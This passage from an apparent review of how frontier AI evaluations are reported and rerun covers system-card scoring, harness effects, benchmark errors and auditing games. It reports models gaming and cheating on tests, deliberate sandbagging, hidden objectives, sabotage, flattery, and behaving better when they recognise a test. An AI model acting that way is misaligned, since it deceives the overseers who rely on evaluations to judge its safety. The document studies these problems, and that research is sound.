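For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card earned full or partial marks on at least one benchmark. For eight of those, at least one card earned full marks. Developers could therefore improve their cards a good deal just by copying one another. No card met the other seven criteria, which most notably include a sample question, a full account of elicitation and a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. STREAM's own rule requires full marks on every item, so by that rule none of the three cards gave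 enough information for independent scrutiny. The rule is strict, because some items, such as a forecast, aren't needed to assess the test.

One benchmark in the o3 card shows how much a missing detail can matter. Reed and colleagues examined how OpenAI reported results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to test whether a model can find what has gone wrong in laboratory procedures.

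| Detail | In the o3 card | Why a reader would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Present: multiple choice with one right answer | To give a model the same task |
| Effect of that format on the score | Missing | To tell whether the test was too easy |
| Score | Present: 59 per cent, the same as the older o1 | To compare with a rerun |
| Labelled confidence interval | Missing | To tell whether a different score is just chance |
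| Human experts' scores | Present | To see what 59 per cent means |
| Sample question | Missing | To judge difficulty and relevance |
| Full account of elicitation | Missing | To give the model the same help |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Missing | To know whether 59 per cent is close to a danger level |

The equal scores suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. SecureBio later gave both models its recommended, harder version of the test, in which they had to identify every correct answer rather than just one. o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because neither model could score much above 59 per cent. The format may not explain the whole difference in results, since OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio published its recommendation after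 the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could not have told readers that it was departing from that recommendation. But OpenAI could have explained how its choice of format might affect the score, as it did when it changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

Google's card reported the same virology test with labelled confidence intervals, but compared Gemini only with older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications to Google's results on six benchmarks. Gemini beat the experts on three and may have matched them on the others. That is more worrying than the improvement over older models shown in Google's chart. The comparison with experts isn't entirely fair, though, because they took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

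Anthropic's card included a private test with 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". The card gave no sample questions, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required the model to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure, and outsiders couldn't find the questions elsewhere.

Reed and colleagues handled disagreements more carefully than many auditors do. Two analysts independently scored most of the benchmarks, all three authors discussed the results, and each company had a chance to object. They settled a few disagreements by majority vote. Only one analyst initially scored Gemini, and the paper doesn't report how often the analysts' first marks differed on the other cards. All three authors had helped to write STREAM. Other scorers might reach different totals, but they probably wouldn't disagree much about whether a card contains a sample question.

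A team that wants to rerun a test may be able to find details missing from the system card elsewhere. STREAM, however, gives credit only for information in the system card, so a developer loses marks for leaving out the number of questions even if the benchmark's designers have published it. McCaslin and colleagues chose this rule so that readers would have all the evidence in one place. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* found that for two benchmarks, MLE-bench and OSWorld, the README in the public code had more of the relevant information than the paper. Private tests such as Anthropic's have no such public source.

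The three cards were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers would probably have scored lower. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but nobody seems to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 system card.

### Missing information about the assessors

STREAM includes few questions about the people who ran the test. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation report should also include six kinds of background information:

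- the assessors' expertise and background
- what they tested and for what purpose
- how they tested it
- their access to the model, and their time, money and computing power
- how the developer chose them and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

They add that assessors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 to see how current practice compares, giving each kind of information 0 if it was missing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one.

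| Information | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the assessors tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the assessors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports didn't describe the assessors' access and resources, and none described them thoroughly. Without these details, a low score on a dangerous-capability test is hard to interpret, because a reader can't tell whether the assessors had a week or three months, or whether the model's safeguards blocked their questions. Twelve reports described the assessors' expertise, but only three gave their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations.

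Seventeen reports had no information on how the assessors were chosen or paid. These included all seven reports by Apollo Research (a non-profit evaluator), METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, where readers would most want to know about payment and conflicts of interest. The omission matters less when a company reports its own tests, since readers already know who employs the testers. The scores reflect only what each report contained, so a zero doesn't mean that an assessor had anything to hide.

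Reporting also varied within a single company. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that the company could have included more in the weaker ones. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 21 regulations and other governance frameworks they examined give little guidance on how to report an evaluation.

Some outside assessors now disclose more about their access. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that SecureBio tested a release candidate and that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions, so readers can rule out those filters as the cause of any low score. SecureBio has also published the principles it follows in every assessment, which build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

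### A 2026 system card

The Norwegian research centre Simula has examined a more recent card, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares this card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula studied only the documents and did not test the models.

According to Simula, outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's own testing software or private evaluation methods. Others needed a large computing budget, or settings that customers could not select through the public interface. Better documentation would help with the software and methods, but a university team that had every detail might still be unable to afford the computing.

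Simula also reports that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. If the safeguard activated during a rerun, an outsider could get a lower score than Anthropic and not know why. When Simula did its analysis, customers could not have rerun any evaluation, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.

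Simula also criticises how Anthropic presented results that it did publish. The card included tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research, which Simula describes as working against attempts to test the model's behaviour. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that the model reads) and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula objects that Anthropic reported these setbacks beneath a reassuring headline. The sevenfold ratio doesn't by itself show how often the behaviour occurs, so the risk could still be fairly low. But readers could use the published results to question Anthropic's summary, so the reassuring headline is a different problem from a missing protocol.

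OpenAI and Google did not do better overall. Simula found similar limits on reproducibility in their cards, and comparable safety setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (when a model has seen test questions during training). However, Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

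### The cost and danger of full detail

Developers have two reasonable objections to standards like these. Safety teams often work to tight release schedules, so writing more documentation takes time from testing. Some details could also help an attacker, especially in biology, where a sample question might name a dangerous pathogen or a way to modify it.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to design STREAM around both problems. They provide a three-page template, and a developer can describe the threats it considers and its standard elicitation methods once for all its tests. From sample answers they wrote, they estimate that a few sentences are enough for many items. The samples describe an invented model, so nobody had to search through weeks of records to write them. But a developer that has run a careful test should already know how many questions it asked, how many times it ran them and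 what safeguards were on.

The standard also lets developers summarize a good deal. A developer can briefly describe its grading instructions instead of publishing them, and it can keep graders anonymous. It can hide the pathogen and the main steps in a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. It can also get credit for sensitive information it leaves out if it shows that information to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the card. For example, a company could keep its best methods for getting around safeguards secret from the public while an outside expert confirms that its testers tried hard enough.

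The objections explain some omissions much better than others. A company may have good reason to withhold its full elicitation methods, which could help attackers or competitors. Publishing even one test question carries some risk, although Reed and colleagues point out that this contaminates future training data far less than publishing the whole test. Danger and cost are not convincing reasons to omit a confidence interval, the number of runs or published scores for human experts.

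Summaries and redactions make a test harder to rerun. A reader can use a redacted question to judge how hard a test is, but can't give it to another model. An outside body's statement about elicitation may be good evidence that the developer did the work properly, but a second team still won't know which prompts to use. Brundage and colleagues therefore define a frontier AI audit as work based on deep, secure access to non-public information, so that auditors can use that information to check claims.

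## What happens when evaluations are run again

Few published evaluation results can be compared with a second party's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases.

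Such a difference doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, because one organisation may have used a different prompt or let the model write a longer answer. Readers usually can't find out whether this happened. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed for a rerun. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers none. These figures describe entries in a database, so they may miss a setting that a developer mentioned only in the text of a system card.

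In a few cases, testers have published enough about repeated or altered tests to show why the results moved.

### Three completions in ten, then six

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". To take it over completely, a model must carry out an attack of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

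The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10. Both checkpoints might really finish the task half the time, with the difference due to chance.

If the two checkpoints were equally good and together finished 9 of their 20 attempts, chance alone would split the nine successes six to three or more unevenly about 37 per cent of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a difference. AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change in success rate from 30 to 60 per cent, and it allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

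The comparison does at least show that both checkpoints can complete the attack, since a single success is enough to establish that. The newer checkpoint is probably also more reliable. Part of the evidence for this is that it finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint had never finished it.

These intervals cover only the chance variation between repeated attempts on one network. They don't include the uncertainty about how the model would do on other networks, especially defended ones. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

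AISI published the number of attempts, the token budget and the fact that the checkpoint had changed. Readers need the number of attempts to judge how much of the rise from 30 to 60 per cent might be chance. If AISI had not disclosed the new checkpoint, readers might have taken the two results for repeated tests of the same model and averaged them.

### More tokens, higher scores

AISI also uses a set of shorter hacking tasks to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given probability, which AISI sets at 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

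AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task for these estimates, and acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. Six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. Without a limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

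AISI's low token limit lets it compare new models with old ones. But a second team that allowed 50 million tokens would get different scores from the same model on the same tasks, and would need to know AISI's limit to understand why. The published time horizon is best treated as an underestimate of what an attacker could do.

### One model, two harnesses

The harness can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of simple games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

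In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses "compaction", summarising a long conversation so that the model can continue it. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses with six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
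|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, but this hardly matters because the gap is 36 points instead of 37 when both harnesses use maximum effort. At low effort, the gap is 80 points. In the Standard harness, Astra also did worse with a little reasoning than with none, so the effect of an unreported setting can be hard to guess.

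OpenAI had already offered an explanation for gaps like these in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

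OpenAI benefits from higher scores, and the settings it recommended are features of its own service, so ARC Prize's results with Astra are stronger evidence. ARC Prize designed the benchmark and ran the model both ways. It now reports both scores, with labels, on its leaderboard.

At first, many readers compared scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9 per cent, and news coverage compared this with Sol's 7.8. TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is about eight times Sol's score but far from perfect.

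ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the other harness to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second is more relevant to a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because an attacker would choose whichever harness worked best. A developer that tested a model's hacking ability in a harness with poor memory might conclude that the model is well below a threshold that it would easily cross in an ordinary product.

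Harnesses don't always make so much difference. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved its tests of software skills from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source program that AISI developed. It ran five models on the same tasks in both. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. (METR's time horizons are for a 50 per cent chance of success unless stated otherwise.) These changes were small compared with the confidence intervals, although a task-by-task comparison found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria. When METR repeated the comparison with three models on a newer set of tasks, the results were almost identical.

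### Three answers from the same attempts

Scoring rules can change a result even when nobody runs the model again. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score.

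METR then had to decide what to do with the attempts in which the model had cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns the most about a strong model.

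Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with software engineering for exploiting a bug in the test, though someone worried about sabotage might also care about the ability to exploit bugs. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models.

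If METR had published only the first figure, a second team with the same data and a different rule could have reported a time horizon more than 20 times as long, and readers could not have reconciled the two. Even a team that used METR's rule might get a different result. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, and the result also depends on whether the testers notice the cheating.

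### New tasks and a corrected formula

METR's January revision also changed the task set, which grew from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to chance, and a small share to the new harness.

Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but together they made progress appear faster. The models had not changed, but older ones now looked weaker and newer ones stronger. As a result, the estimated doubling time for the horizon, using models released since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

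Two months later, METR (2026) described the effects of a mistake in its statistical model. Correcting it had cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older ones. METR made the correction using existing records of the models' attempts, without running any model again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can do this kind of work too.

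A correction of 20 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty for the strongest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little left to show the upper limit of its ability. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's later capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

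Time horizons depend on how long tasks take people, which is also uncertain and expensive to measure again. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks. If a second team hired faster experts, every task would seem shorter and every model's time horizon would shrink, even if the models solved the same tasks.

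### Errors in the tests themselves

After examining its tasks, METR removed 15 and changed 53, generally because they had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, had worse flaws. It has 500 tasks, each a real software fault, and automatic tests that check whether a model has fixed it. OpenAI paid programmers to screen the tasks in 2024, but in February 2026 it published an audit of 138 that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

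That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. A model that always wrote correct code might therefore score only about 84 per cent, unless it happened to write the particular solutions the tests expected. The problems were public, so OpenAI could inspect them, but it also found that leading models had been trained on some of them. A model that reproduces the original repair from its training data could pass even an unfair test.

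Keeping a benchmark's problems private doesn't prevent errors in them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps most of its FrontierMath problems private. The corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), followed a review that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Epoch could find the errors because it had the problems and their answers, which an outsider with only the scores would have lacked.

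Broken questions usually lower a model's score. This is unfair to the model in a test of programming or mathematics, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it makes the model look safer. If a fault in the simulated machines made four of the 40 tasks in the invented hacking test impossible, a model would have to solve 20 of the remaining 36 to reach the threshold. The effective threshold would be about 56 per cent, though the developer would think it was 50.

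### Joint tests by government institutes

Some governments have run tests together, partly to find out why results differ. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies from several countries, presented its first joint exercise in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, use of several languages, and whether it made false statements about a text it was given. Meta had released the model's weights, so the institutes did not depend on a developer's private interface. They treated the exercise as a pilot for later ones.

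The next exercise focused on language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes how participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Both an AI grader and human reviewers marked the answers.

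The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability, which the participants checked against human judgments, varied in the same way. This makes the safeguard results harder to interpret, because a low safety score in one language could reflect a weak safeguard, an awkward translation or a grading error. The participants recommended translations that suit the local culture, more rigorous testing of the grader's instructions, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

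A third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led those on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* explains that the participants cared more about problems of method than about the models' scores. This was sensible because an agent test adds tools, time limits and a long record of actions, and two laboratories may handle any of these differently.

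These exercises led to shared datasets and advice on method, but not to a protocol that every institute must follow. Two institutes could still test the same frontier model and publish scores that readers can't compare.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models. Both published their results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own internal tests, and each relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests.

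Anthropic mostly put the models in simulated situations that gave them a chance to misbehave. It found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, such as those about drugs or weapons. OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models. Almost all the models, from both companies, sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions.

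OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. It read some of the jailbreak results by hand to see how much of the gap came from errors by its automated grader. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models refused less and made more false statements. Scoring that penalises only false answers favours Claude, while also penalising refusals helps OpenAI's models.

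The exercise was not an attempt to reproduce the results in either company's system cards. OpenAI cautioned against exact comparisons because each company had different access to its own models and knew them far better than the other's. For example, Anthropic may know which settings get the best performance from Claude but have to guess for o3. A test that a company developed on its own models may also focus on faults the company had already found in them.

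In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for running simulated situations of this kind, which lets other teams apply a similar method without an arrangement between two companies. Both companies had already released newer models, GPT-5 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, a few weeks before the joint findings came out.

### When the model is gone

Readers can still use a result about an old model, but they may not be able to check it. When METR moved to its new tasks and harness in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR had run two models, o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4, on the new tasks before they were withdrawn, but only with the old harness. It had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest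 part of the trend.

Assessors may also need access to earlier versions of a model. Settling whether AISI's second checkpoint of Mythos Preview was really better than the first, for example, would take dozens more attempts with each. Developers could make this possible by keeping old checkpoints available to assessors under fixed identifiers, at least for as long as people rely on the results.

Evaluators can rerun tests on the same model if its weights are open, because a developer can't withdraw or alter a copy that someone has already downloaded. Rerunning them can still be difficult. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, but METR did not re-estimate the model, which would have required major changes to the software that lets models use tools. Very large open models also need expensive hardware, and two teams may get slightly different results if one compresses the weights to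 save memory. Most of the models with the strongest dangerous capabilities are closed.

Open-source test software helps with closed models too. If two teams use Inspect, each can read the other's code to see how the harness gave the model its tools and when it stopped an attempt. They still have to choose the prompt, the token limit and the number of attempts, and they need the tasks. ARC Prize publishes its testing software but holds back the games it uses for official scores, so an outsider can run only the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on those in the official harness, while its official leaderboard score was 7.8 per cent. An outsider's rerun could therefore score well above the official result even if it was done correctly.

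The outsider would also need money. ARC Prize's scores for Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, and the 12 in the table cost roughly $360,000 in total. Checking only the two headline scores would cost a university about $45,000.

Checking published records of individual attempts costs less than running the evaluation again, and the records remain useful after the model is retired. If they include what the model did in each attempt, readers can apply their own rule for what counts as cheating. The records can't show how the model would have responded to another prompt or a larger token budget, because that requires running the model.

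## Controlled experiments on what deeper access reveals

An assessor who runs a test correctly may still miss a fault in the model, and usually nobody can tell what the assessor missed. Some researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they train a known fault into a model and have people investigate the model without telling them what the fault is. The researchers can then measure how often investigators find the fault and whether more access helps.

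### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high marks from the automated scoring used in its training, even when this made its answers worse, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

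The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts that might provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret.

This result fits the idea that deeper access helps, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. That team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The other three teams received both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which of the two mattered.

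Later work on the same challenge used AI agents as the investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that uncovered a hidden goal using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, which help people understand a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that translates internal activity into sentences. These agents found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents without the tool, and could do so without the training data. Investigators with a good view of a model's internal activity may therefore not need that data. But the tool also makes things up, and might, for example, name a king whom a passage about a royal dynasty never mentions. Anthropic both built and tested the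 tool.

### Models that underperform deliberately

A model is sandbagging when it does worse on a test than it could. If the invented hacking model were sandbagging when it solved 12 of 40 tasks, its score would be a poor measure of the danger. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), AISI and its partners tested whether investigators could catch such a model. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests. Another team of three or four people had to work out which models were underperforming, and could use more methods at each stage.

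| Stage | Methods allowed | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game, with simpler models | Reading transcripts, trying different prompts | 40 person-hours | Mostly successful, but missed one sandbagging model |
| Final game, phase one | The same, plus measuring internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final game, phase two | Training the models further | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

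Only two of the five models in the final game were sandbagging, so a team that accused all five would also have got two right. In phase one, the investigators missed one of the two and accused all three honest models, whose odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, looked suspicious in the transcripts. Measurements of internal activity correctly pointed to one sandbagging model but also produced false alarms, and the investigators had trouble knowing when to trust the measurements.

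Further training was the most useful method. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so improvement alone didn't prove sandbagging. This matters less to an assessor who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after training is the better guide either way.

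The training worked only when the correct answer came from the same kind of task as the test. An assessor would therefore need permission to train the model, and at least one good solution for each kind of task.

Taylor and colleagues caution that artificial sandbagging may be easier to train away than sandbagging that arises by itself. They used one team of investigators and ten models across the two games, so they don't present the results as detection rates.

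Investigators do much better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent used Anthropic's pre-release audit methods on five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. The pair identified all three and accused neither of the other two. An audit that catches open sabotage may still miss a model that conceals its behaviour.

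### Audits by AI agents

Human investigators are expensive, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human investigators with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. A separate AI model judged whether any of the ten was right.

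| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings that the model had to use in its replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus one of these three methods, but with the agent writing every prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
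| Chat, plus summaries of tests by Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods were all black-box. They worked well only when another AI model wrote a large batch of varied prompts, because the agent used the methods poorly by itself.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest quarter of the models, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing. On the hardest quarter, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

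The agent was part of the problem. For one model that cheated on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder showed activity related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Changes meant to make models honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

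These results don't show that a member of the public could investigate as well as someone with privileged access. A chat service normally adds its own formatting to every message, but one of the best methods requires sending text without it. The agent also never had the training data or permission to train the models, which seem to have been the most useful kinds of access in the two games with human teams. Since there was something hidden in every model, the experiment couldn't measure false accusations, the main failing of AISI's investigators.

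### Models that recognise a test

Games like these usually start with a fault that researchers planted. In an ordinary safety evaluation, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though some use the term for the recognition alone. Recognition and changed behaviour need separate measurements, because a model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

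*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognize tests by showing them 746 records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The newest model from each of three companies scored highest in its family, with 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. No comparable scores seem to have been published for the models released in September 2026.

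A badly chosen set of questions can lower a model's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between some models. Asking models about testing also draws their attention to the possibility of a test, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted.

Developers more often count how many times a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI results showing that this count can wrongly suggest that evaluation awareness is declining. Claude Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility of a test unprompted in 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. But when AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 12.5 per cent of the time.

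There is good evidence that models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test, but the effect isn't consistent. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing remarks about testing from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In another comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* also found significant effects on safety behaviour, which differed between models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that open-weight reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test.

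If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a perfectly reproducible result can be a poor guide to how it behaves in use. Suppose a model sabotages 1 per cent of tasks when it thinks it is being tested and 10 per cent when it doesn't. If it recognises 80 per cent of test tasks, its measured rate is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 10), or 2.8 per cent. If it mistakes 10 per cent of real tasks for tests, its rate in use is (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 10), or 9.1 per cent. A second team with the same tasks, checkpoint and harness would also measure about 2.8 per cent, and more runs would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate in use.

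*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

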